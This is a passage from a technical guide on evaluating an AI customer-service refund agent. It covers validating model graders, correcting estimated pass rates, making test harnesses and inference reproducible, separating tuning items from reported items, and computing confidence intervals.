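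Nagl and colleagues then tested whether the model could replace a reviewer. Their test compares the model with each reviewer, and the model passes if it does at least as well as half of them. It passed on solutions that people had written, alone or with AI, matching or beating three of five reviewers. It matched none on solutions that AI had written alone, and the other five models they tried as graders also did worse on these. This matters to the shop because AI writes all of its agent's replies.

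Both results rest on very little data. Each reviewer graded between 7 and 21 solutions, though the test's designers recommend 50 to 100, and the uncertainty range for the pass runs from clear failure to near-perfect success. The failure is uncertain too, because the model counts as matching a reviewer only if the result is statistically clear, which 15 solutions seldom allow.

The kappa between the model and the law reviewers is almost the same as the kappa between the grader and the shop's staff. In law, that puts the model within the normal range of expert opinion. The shop's staff rarely disagree about whether a purchase date is right, so there it means the grader is missing errors a person would catch.

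### Testing with altered replies

The labelled replies may not include every kind of error, so the shop should also test the grader on altered replies, as it did with its program checks. If the shop changes "our limit is 30 days" to "our limit is 14 days", the grader should fail the reply. Adding only blank lines should not change the verdict.

A grader has to keep its verdict after harmless edits and change it after edits that change the correct verdict. Chen and colleagues tested both on seven models that judged whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Three people decided which edits changed the correct verdict. When the researchers set each grader's threshold so that it kept its verdict after about 94.5% of harmless edits, it changed its verdict after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

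The graders detected edits that broadened a claim more often than edits that made it more certain. This suggests testing whether the shop's grader detects the change from "your money should arrive by Friday" to "your money will arrive by Friday". Such edits are subtle, and the same grader might be much better at detecting a wrong date.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software for tests like these from RAND, a research organisation. The software rewords answers, changes their length or layout, or reverses their meaning. It also resubmits answers unchanged. People can inspect the altered versions before they go to the grader. The team tested four models from 2024 and 2025 as graders and found that none was reliable on all four benchmarks.

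They also conclude that changes in layout make the graders less reliable than changes in wording do. The evidence for this is thin. Three of the benchmarks had only ten examples per test, so a grader that got five right might have a true accuracy anywhere from 24% to 76%. When the graders scored student essays from 1 to 6, they averaged 35% to 53% on the layout tests and only 37.5% on the test that resubmitted unchanged essays, so the layout may have had nothing to do with the low accuracy. On one of the other benchmarks, the graders did better with new layouts than with new wording.

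The tests on agent transcripts are closest to the shop's case. The software edited 16 transcripts so that the agent broke a rule, and people had to correct 14 of them before they were usable. Claude Opus 4.5 missed the violation in five of the 16, and the other three models missed two each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly rejected four of 16 acceptable transcripts. The differences between models could be due to chance because the samples are small, but the results are still a reason to plant errors in whole conversations as well as in single replies.

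### Biases that have shrunk and biases that remain

Early studies of model graders found that they favoured longer answers. In Norman and colleagues' study, the correlation between a reply's extra length and the grader's preference was below 0.011 for all 21 models. They compare this with 2023 studies in which length and style accounted for 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts, though the measures differ. They used only one prompt and don't claim that the bias has gone. The correlations are also surprisingly low, because Chen and colleagues could reproduce 67% of people's votes on the same benchmark from surface features alone, and a grader that agreed with those votes might show some link with length. The bias has probably shrunk, but a shop whose agent writes long replies should still test for it.

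Position bias, a grader's tendency to prefer whichever of two replies comes first, or second, has also shrunk in the best models. Earlier studies found that swapping the order changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. Norman and colleagues found an average of 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, and only about 2% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small models can still be badly affected. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts each time it repeated a comparison, yet it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Swapping the replies exposed this bias, which repeating the test would have missed. The shop's grader judges one reply at a time, so it avoids the problem unless the shop later uses it to compare two versions of the agent.

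Graders might also prefer text from their own model family. BenGER's results are somewhat reassuring because six graders from several companies ranked the 12 tested systems in nearly the same order. The main grader's ranking correlated with the others at 0.92 to 0.97.

Studies from 2026 found that language model graders differ in strictness, make errors that many models share, and respond weakly to small but important changes. These problems are harder to remove than position bias because they have no fix like swapping the two replies, so the shop has to compare the grader's judgments with people's.

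### Correcting the reported score

The shop now runs the grader on 1,000 more replies, and the grader passes 86% of them. Because it passes too many bad replies, the true rate is probably lower. Two common ways to estimate the true rate give different answers.

One uses the grader's error rates. Let s be the share of good replies that the grader passes (its sensitivity, here 0.95), c the share of bad replies that it fails (its specificity, here 0.60) and θ the true pass rate. The grader's passes consist of good replies that it correctly passes and bad ones that it wrongly passes, so its pass rate p is:

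p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ:

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

With the shop's figures, θ is (0.86 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or about 84%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper.

The other method, prediction-powered inference, uses a small sample graded by both people and the model to estimate the model's bias, as *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) explains. On the 200 test replies, the grader passed 84% and staff passed 80%, so the grader overstated the pass rate by four points. Subtracting four points from 86% gives a corrected pass rate of 82%.

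Both methods would estimate 80% if the grader had passed 84% of the new replies. They differ in how they treat the extra two points. The error-rate method assumes that the grader handles good and bad replies as it did before, but allows the proportion of good replies to change. Since the grader passes many bad replies, each point of real improvement raises its pass rate by only 0.55 points, so a two-point rise implies a real improvement of 3.6 points. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the 200 labelled replies are a random sample of the same kind of replies as the 1,000, so the grader should overstate the proportion of good replies by the same amount, on average, in both sets.

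If all the replies come from the same month and the same version of the agent, prediction-powered inference is the safer choice. If the 1,000 come from a new version, that method's assumption fails unless staff label a sample of the new replies. The error-rate method can still work, but only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new version's output, an assumption that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. Those rates could easily change, for example if the new version makes fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones. Staff should therefore label at least some replies from every new version.

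### How much information the grader adds

A standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary by chance from one sample to the next. For the shop's figures, the standard errors are:

| Estimate | Pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 80% | 2.8 points |
| Grader alone, uncorrected | 86% | 1.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | 82% | 2.7 points |
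| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 81% | 2.4 points |
| Correction for error rates | 84% | 4.0 points |

The uncorrected grader's estimate has the smallest standard error because it uses the most graded replies, but it is biased. Grading another 10,000 replies would reduce the standard error further but would not reduce the bias.

Untuned prediction-powered inference reduces the standard error only from 2.8 points to 2.7. Its variance has two parts. The grader's pass rate on the 1,000 replies contributes 0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000, or 0.00012. The difference between staff and grader on the 200 labelled replies contributes 0.1184 / 200, or 0.00059. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.027. The second part is much larger because staff and grader disagree on 12% of replies, and more verdicts from the grader can't reduce it.

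The human labels alone have a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 / 200, or 0.00080. Staff would need about 225 labels instead of 200 to match the combined estimate's variance without the grader. The grader's 1,000 verdicts therefore save about 25 human labels, or 75 minutes of one person's time.

The tuned version gives the grader less weight when it is less accurate. It multiplies the difference between the grader's two pass rates, 86% and 84%, by the factor that minimizes the variance. Here the factor is about 0.55, so the estimate rises from 80% to only 81%, and the 1,000 verdicts improve precision about as much as 86 more labels would. A better grader would help much more. If it disagreed with staff on just 3% of replies, with as many false passes as false fails, even the untuned standard error would fall to about 1.8 points, which would otherwise take more than 500 labels.

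Published gains are also moderate. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports tests of two question-answering systems. Adding a model grader to the human labels narrowed the confidence intervals to 91% and 86% of their original width with the best earlier untuned method, and to 78% and 71% with the paper's own method.

### When the correction fails

The error-rate correction has the largest standard error in the table because it divides by s + c − 1, here 0.55, which magnifies every uncertainty in the numerator. The closer the grader is to guessing, the closer this divisor is to zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the condition that the grader must pass good outputs more often than bad ones, but a grader that barely meets it will still give useless estimates. If the shop's grader passed 97% of the new replies, the formula would put the true pass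 rate at 104%. An impossible result like this is a sign that the error rates have changed or that 200 labels were too few to measure them.

A grader that reports no faults is worse, because there is nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for agents that carry out transactions in conversation. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault and reported no faults in one batch. That batch could still have contained almost any number of faults, and only people reading the conversations could narrow the range.

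The correction may make little difference when the grader is good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Where GPT-5.4 had found about 20% of pairs similar, the correction changed the figure by less than one percentage point. It mattered more where the raw rate was only 5% to 8%, because false matches made up a larger share of the pairs counted as similar. The formula would lower a raw rate of 5% to about 2%. The study's conclusions were the same with or without the correction.

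Scores on a scale need a different correction. The simplest is to find how much the grader's scores differ from human scores on average, then subtract that difference from each of the grader's scores. With 100 human-scored essays, Sunkavalli reduced the models' typical error from 191 points to 160, and with ten essays to 167. At a pass mark of 600, the correction cut the share of all essays that one harsh model wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. Shifting every score by the same amount can't fix a grader that ranks essays differently from people.

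None of these methods corrects individual verdicts either. If the true pass rate among the 1,000 replies is 84%, the 140 replies that the grader failed include about 98 bad ones and 42 good ones, and the grader passed about 65 other bad replies. Engineers who read only the failures would waste some time on good replies and miss the bad ones that passed.

### Rechecking after every change of model

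Upgrading a grader to a newer model can substantially change how it scores. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and strictness changed in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms would have seen scores drop sharply even if its students wrote just as well. All the models ran on one company's platform, so changes in how the company served them may have contributed.

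Using one fixed version of the grader keeps the model from changing unnoticed, but the provider can still withdraw that version. During the audit, Sonnet 4 became unavailable after grading the Portuguese essays but before grading the English ones.

Rechecking needn't be expensive. In Sunkavalli's data, having both versions grade the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes. The smallest change, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays. A pass or fail contains less information than a score out of 1,000, so the shop should rerun all 200 of its test replies. Staff have already labelled them, so the only cost is the model calls. The shop then recalculates the error rates and first checks whether the share of bad replies that the grader passes has risen above 40%.

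If the new grader does worse, the shop may have to adapt the prompt. Ryan and colleagues found that metrics developed with one model performed less well when another model ran them, and they recommend refitting the metrics when the model changes. The shop should adjust the prompt using the 100 replies it used to choose the grader. If it adjusts the prompt to fix errors on the 200, those replies are no longer an independent test, and staff will need to label new ones.

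When the shop changes graders, it should have the new grader score the previous agent version's stored replies before it compares the two versions. If the previous version scored 86% with the old grader and the new version scores 89% with the new one, the agent may not have improved at all.

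## Tools and records that make a test repeatable

Suppose the refund agent scores 92% in October and 88% in November, although nobody at the shop has edited it. The agent may have become worse, the provider may have changed the model, the simulated customers may have written differently, or the grader may have become stricter. The shop can narrow down the cause only if its software kept most conditions the same in both tests and recorded the rest.

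### What a test harness does

For each run, the test harness loads an item, restores a clean copy of the order database and starts the agent. It delivers the customer's messages, carries out the agent's tool calls on the copy, and ends the run when the agent finishes or reaches a time limit. Then it calls the graders and saves the transcript.

The harness also applies the shop's rule for crashed runs. For example, if the provider's server fails mid-conversation, the harness can restart the run instead of counting it as a failure.

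An engineer could write a basic harness in a few days. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using an existing one, because this avoids mistakes in custom code and makes the test easier for others to repeat.

Coding choices that look trivial can change a score a lot. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares five models on the same school science questions, asked in two common styles. The model either rates the text of each possible answer separately or is given all the answers and picks a letter. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% in the first style and 72.4% in the second, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, so the gap between them grew from 10 points to 47. These models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to layout, but a team that writes its own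 version of a public test can still easily get scores that don't match anyone else's.

### Choosing a tool

The right tool depends on the task:

| Task | Example of a tool | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Run published question sets on a language model | lm-evaluation-harness | Whether the model's provider reveals token probabilities |
| Test an agent that uses tools | Inspect | How much work it takes to connect your own agent |
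| Test a finished chat application | Moonshot | Whether the application has an interface that software can call |
| Blur, distort or attack the inputs of an image model | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Whether the method needs the model's internal parameters |
| Compare results across versions | MLflow, Weights & Biases | Whether it can store whole transcripts as well as scores |

The UK AI Security Institute created Inspect, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation runs Moonshot, and the research group EleutherAI started lm-evaluation-harness. Biderman and colleagues, who develop lm-evaluation-harness, point out that many standard benchmarks need the probabilities a model gives to possible answers, which many rented models don't provide. Tracking services such as MLflow store the results and settings that a harness sends them, but don't run the tests.

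A tool that nobody maintains may stop working when a provider changes its interface. The Network still recommended Inspect and Moonshot in July 2026, which suggests both were usable then. Before choosing any tool, the shop should check the date of the latest release, see whether the maintainers answer recent bug reports, and try the tool with a current model. These checks matter most for robustness toolkits, since many began as research projects and their makers may no longer maintain them.

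For the refund agent, a harness should meet five criteria:

- **Access to the system.** The harness should call the agent as the website does. Some harnesses can supply their own agent software around a model, and the shop would then be testing that software instead of its own.
- **Isolation of tool use.** Every run should have its own copy of the database, no access to the real payment system, and no internet access unless the item needs it.
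- **Custom graders.** The shop must be able to add its refund check and its model grader.
- **Complete logs.** These should include the grader's inputs and replies as well as the agent's.
- **Export.** The shop should be able to save everything in a common format such as JSON, so that it can still read the records after it stops using the tool.

The shop can settle most of this with a trial of three items: one that the agent passes, one that it fails, and one in which an engineer cuts off the payment tool halfway through. If a colleague can't work out from the exported logs what happened in each run, the shop should try another testing tool.

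### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

The hardest part of a run to repeat is the model's own output. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice of words, yet the same message can still get different replies. This happens in five steps:

1. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score, and at temperature zero the software always takes the highest.
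2. Each score depends on sums of thousands of numbers, and computers round as they add. The order of the additions therefore affects the total. If a machine kept only three digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 would come to 1,000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn. But 4 + 4 + 1,000 would come to 1,010.
3. To save time, a server processes requests from several customers together in a batch. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, may split up the additions differently for batches of different sizes.
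4. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic can slightly change the scores for the shop's request.
5. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a slight change can put the other one ahead. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the reply may differ too.

The shop can get different replies to the same request because it doesn't control the other requests the server receives. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would give the same replies, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025. Engineers often attribute the variation to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, because their many cores work at once and may finish in a different order each time. The article rejects this explanation for ordinary use of language models.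 If a GPU multiplies the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times, it gets exactly the same result every time.

Horace He tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After he replaced the kernels with ones that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

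This is strong evidence for the cause, because He changed only the kernels and the variation disappeared. It doesn't show how often a test score would change, because the experiment used one prompt and counted different texts, not wrong answers. Two texts can differ and both be correct, as when one says Queens and the other says New York City. Variation could matter more for the refund agent. If it asks for the order number in one run and the purchase date in another, the customer's next message will differ, and the refunds may differ too.

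### Software that can repeat a reply exactly

Kernels that add numbers in a fixed order are slower because they can't always use the fastest method for the current batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, 1,000 short replies from a smaller model took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

SGLang, a program for running language models, added a deterministic mode the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests that sent prompts 50 times in batches of varying size and content. One prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, but each prompt produced only one in deterministic mode. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 62% for Thinking Machines Lab's version, but the figures come from different workloads. The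 34% also excludes the slowest of SGLang's three options, which took about 45% to 55% longer than normal.

vLLM, a similar program, also has such a mode, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described it as a beta version in November 2026. It works on many GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, and the developers have checked it with a long list of open models, including DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama 3.

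Later research has looked for faster methods. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output can force a whole batch onto the slower kernels, which cut the server's output by 56% in one test. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of the work the server gives to ordinary fast kernels. It produced 15% to 324% more output than servers with the slower kernels, and it works best when a server has many requests at once and all of them need to be repeatable, as in a large test on a dedicated server.

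Outputs can still vary when requests are sent one at a time. Servers often store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the same text arrives again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested requests sent this way and found that the reuse can change the output, because it changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass. This especially affects agents, which resend the same instructions and earlier messages at every step. *Vosti* (2026) therefore argues that the whole server must be deterministic, including its scheduling and storage, and not only the kernels.

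A shop can switch on one of these modes if it runs an open model on its own server, but if it rents its model, the provider has to offer the mode. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* includes commands for checking that the mode works.

The shop should then be careful with seeds. A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, so the same seed gives the same choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a seed controls only the sampling of words, while the arithmetic and the server need their own controls. SGLang's deterministic mode controls both and uses 42 as the seed unless the tester changes it. A tester who runs each item five times without changing the seed will get five identical replies, and the agent will appear perfectly consistent. With five different seeds, the replies can vary as they would with real customers, and an engineer can still reproduce any one of them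 to find a bug.

### Controlling the other sources of variation

The model's replies are only one of the things that can change between two tests:

| Source of variation | Control | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Set and record a seed, if the server accepts one | The scores from which the server samples |
| Batching and order of arithmetic | Use a deterministic mode on your own server | Everything, on most rented servers |
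| Unannounced model updates | Request a dated version of the model | The provider's software and hardware |
| Provider settings | Fix and record every setting you can see | Settings the provider doesn't reveal |
| Live websites | Replay saved copies of the pages | Nothing, but the copies become outdated |
| Simulated customers | Fix their model, instructions and seed | Their wording, especially after the agent's replies change |
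| Model grader | Fix its model and rubric | Some verdicts on borderline replies |

Providers often offer a general model name that always points to the latest version. This is convenient for a website, but it makes a test hard to repeat because the model can change from one day to the next. A dated name specifies the version, but the provider can still change the servers that run it. To catch such changes, the shop could run the same 20 items every morning and investigate if the results shift for several days in a row.

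Companies that serve the same open model may quantise it (store its parameters with fewer digits to save memory) or limit how much text it can read. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. The Network advises evaluators to compare their first results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference before paying for a full test.

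If the refund agent checks parcels on a courier's website, the harness can save the pages once and serve the same copies in every run. When the agent requests a page the harness didn't save, the harness should mark the run invalid, because the agent may have done nothing wrong. The shop also needs a few runs on the live site, because the saved pages won't change if the courier redesigns it.

The harness should also set the clock to 14 March, when the customer writes. The customer bought the cracked kettle on 2 March, so the 30-day limit passes on 1 April. If the harness uses the real date, the correct answer to this item changes on 2 April, and an agent that rightly refuses the refund will start to fail.

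Simulated customers can follow a script or use a language model. A script repeats exactly but can't respond to unexpected questions. A language model can, but in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, changing the model that played the customer changed one agent's success rate by almost nine points. The shop should therefore use the same simulated customer when it compares two versions of its agent.

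To measure the grader's share of the variation, the shop can grade the same stored transcripts twice, as in *Behind Aggregate Scores*.

### How much the setup can change a score

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from 2026, shows what happens when people compare scores from different setups. It is a collection of simple 2D games with no instructions. An AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tests models with two harnesses.

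ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long games so that the model can continue. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, its best result there, and 98.6% with the adapter. Its best adapter score, 99.9%, came at a different effort level.

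The harness also changed how much reasoning effort affected Astra's scores. Across all effort levels, its scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter and from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness. Testers who used only one of these setups might therefore reach very different conclusions about how much reasoning effort matters.

OpenAI had found the cause in July while investigating low scores for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of removing them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.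 OpenAI had an interest in showing that the score understated its model's ability, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra support this finding.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it reached this score only with the provider adapter. It scored 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

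Some scores in the results table aren't directly comparable because they come from different setups. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% with the Standard harness, and two months later GPT-6 scored 99.95% with the adapter, a rise of 92 points. With the Standard harness for both, the rise is about 55 points.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory help in OpenAI's experiment and still scored only 38.3%. The games differed, but a 60-point gap is hard to explain without a better model.

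The Standard harness is a legitimate way to compare models under equal, minimal conditions, and the adapter is a legitimate way to show what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The shop wants to know how its agent will treat customers, so its test should keep or discard reasoning exactly as the website does. If the test harness dropped the order record from a long conversation and the website didn't, the agent could fail the test for a reason that wouldn't occur on the website.

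### Keeping tuning items apart from reported ones

Engineers will want to improve the agent's instructions, often called its prompt, by trying different versions. If they choose the version that scores best on the 200 test items and report that score, it will be too high.

Part of the excess is luck, as with the choice of a prompt for the grader. Suppose the engineers try ten prompts, and the agent has a 90% chance of passing any item with each of them. The ten scores will differ by chance, and the best will be about 93% on average. On new items, that prompt would average 90% again. The other part comes from fitting the prompt to the test. If an engineer sees the agent fail on a cracked kettle and adds a sentence about cracked kettles, that item will pass, but the new sentence won't help a customer with a torn coat.

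The Network calls the failure to separate these items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It suggests dividing the items into three sets:

- two to five items for first experiments
- 70% to 80% for tuning the prompt and settings
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over

The percentages are a starting point, and the Network notes that the number of items in a set usually matters more. For the shop, 20% would leave only 40 conversations for the final score, so each would be worth 2.5 points. The shop would do better to keep all 200 for reporting and write another 100 for tuning, based on old support conversations.

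Variants of the same case must stay in the same set. If the tuning set has one wording of the kettle message and the reporting set has another, the engineers have in effect already seen the second one. The shop also has to replace any reporting items that someone has used to fix the prompt, as with the labelled replies for testing the grader.

### A record of one run

The shop should save enough about each run for another engineer to set it up again. In the record below, a commit is a saved version of the code with its own identifier. An environment image is a saved copy of the operating system, programs and files that a run uses. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the checksum changes.

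This is a record for one run of the kettle item, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 2026-12-02-0417, attempt 3 of 5 |
| Purpose | Final test before release, not debugging |
| Test item | kettle-cracked-01, from reporting set v2.1.0 |
| Agent | Code commit 8f3c2d1, including instructions v14 and tool definitions |
| Model | Version dated 2026-10-14, requested and confirmed in the server's reply |
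| Provider and settings | Rented from the developer; temperature 0.7; medium reasoning effort; earlier reasoning kept; normal safeguards on |
| Environment image | refund-test, checksum 41b7e09c; no internet access |
| Order database | Snapshot 12, checksum c90a55d2 |
| Clock | 14 March 2026, 10:00 |
| Simulated customer | Model version dated 2026-08-03, instructions v5 |
| Seeds | Agent 1003, customer 2003; neither provider guarantees identical output |
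| Graders | Refund and identity checks from commit 8f3c2d1; model grader dated 2026-09-20 with rubric v3 |
| Errors | One server timeout; the harness sent the request again |
| Result | One refund of £40 to the right order; identity checked first; explanation and tone passed |
| Transcripts | Full agent, customer, tool and grader logs in 0417.json, checksum 7de214f8 |

The harness should fill in all of this automatically, because people forget to write down settings they haven't changed. If the run's purpose isn't recorded, someone looking for last month's score could mistakenly use one from a debugging run in which half the tools were switched off.

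An engineer can use this record to restore the exact item, database, clock and code. The program checks give the same verdicts on the stored transcript every time, and anyone can recalculate the pass rate from the stored results. If the shop later finds a mistake in its refund check, it can correct the check and rescore all the old conversations without rerunning the agent.

The agent, the simulated customer and the model grader all use rented models, so a new attempt at the same conversation may contain different words, take another route or get another verdict. The shop can still expect a similar pass rate over many runs, and how similar depends on the number of items and runs. If it moved all three models to its own deterministic server, it could repeat whole conversations, but only with the same hardware and software versions. Thinking Machines Lab notes that even a fixed calculation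 may give a different result on another GPU or a new software version.

Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody can repeat a test run that used it. The stored transcript is the only evidence of how that version of the agent behaved.

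## Choosing the number of runs and the pass mark

The number of runs the shop needs depends on what it has to decide. The finance director wants to know what share of conversations the agent handles correctly. The head of customer service wants to know whether a new version is worse than the old one. Both want to be sure that the agent almost never pays a late refund. With its 200 items, the shop can roughly estimate the share handled correctly and, with some care, make a useful comparison of the two versions, but it can learn very little about rare failures such as late refunds.

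### Estimating a pass rate

The cheaper model the shop considered for its agent passed 160 of 200 items, or 80%. If the items are a random sample of customers' problems, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors (about 5.5 points) each way, from 74.5% to 85.5%. If the shop repeated the test many times with new items, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true pass rate.

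A more precise estimate needs many more items because the interval shrinks only with the square root of their number. Halving the interval means going from 200 items to 800, and narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 1,540.

The usual formula is less reliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 tests with known true accuracy. With 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When every item passes, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate. If the agent passes all 20 items on identity checks, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 160 passes out of 200, it runs from 73.9% to 85.0%, close to the usual interval.

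None of these intervals allows for errors by the grader, which need their own correction.

### More items or more runs

If the shop runs each of its 200 items five times, it shouldn't put 1,000 into the formula. An agent that can't handle split payments will fail the split-payment item all five times, and the shop will still have tested only one such case.

A pass rate can be wrong because the shop happened to choose easy or hard items, or because the agent happened to do well or badly in those runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. With n items and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

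(V_items + V_runs / K) / n

V_items is how much the agent's true pass rate varies from item to item, and V_runs is the average variance between runs of the same item. Running each item more times reduces only the second term, while adding items reduces both.

The shop can estimate V_runs from five runs of each item. If p is the share of an item's runs that passed, the shop calculates p(1 − p), multiplies it by 5/4 to correct for the small number of runs, and averages over all items. Suppose the result is 0.035. At a pass rate of 80%, the total variance of a single result is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, which leaves 0.125 for V_items. The shop can then compare its options:

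| Design | Runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one run each | 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 200 items, five runs each | 1,000 | ±5.0 points |
| 200 items, unlimited runs | no limit | ±4.9 points |
| 1,000 items, one run each | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

Here 78% of the variance comes from differences between items. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it to measure how consistent agents are. The higher the correlation, the less the shop gains from repeating items. In an experiment from *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed 83 tasks every time and solved 10 every time, so results varied between runs on only 35 tasks.

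Lowering the temperature to make the runs agree doesn't solve the problem. In Miller's example, a model's chance of being right on true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. V_runs falls to zero, but V_items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra runs can't reduce it.

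Similar test items also give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a mathematics benchmark that builds many variants of a problem from one template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score's standard deviation across samples was 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

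A textbook correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related items in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. For Qiu's templates, ρ was about 0.74. If the shop's five rewordings of each message were as closely related, its 1,000 reworded messages would give only as much information as about 250 independent ones. Results on coding tasks from the same software project were much less correlated, with ρ near 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects gave as much information as about 26 chosen at random.

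### Accuracy on these items and on items like them

If the shop's test items cover every refund rule in its policy, an engineer may only want to know how often the agent follows the rules on those items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls performance on the exact questions in the test benchmark accuracy. It calls performance on all questions like them generalized accuracy.

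Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same estimate but very different margins of error. For benchmark accuracy, only the variation between runs matters, so the shop's 1,000 runs give 80% ± 1.2 points. For generalized accuracy, the same runs give 80% ± 5.0 points. The finance director needs the wider interval because next month's customers will bring new problems. That interval still assumes that the test items resemble those problems. If staff filled the test with difficult cases, the agent will probably do better than 80% with customers, but no formula can give the size of the difference.

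According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, evaluators often report one accuracy figure without stating whether they mean benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, or generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of questions. The usual standard error is too large for benchmark accuracy. It is valid for generalized accuracy, though running each question several times can reduce it. Two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set of questions.

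Keller and colleagues propose a more precise method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. In a simple version, the difficulties follow a bell curve, and the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 1.

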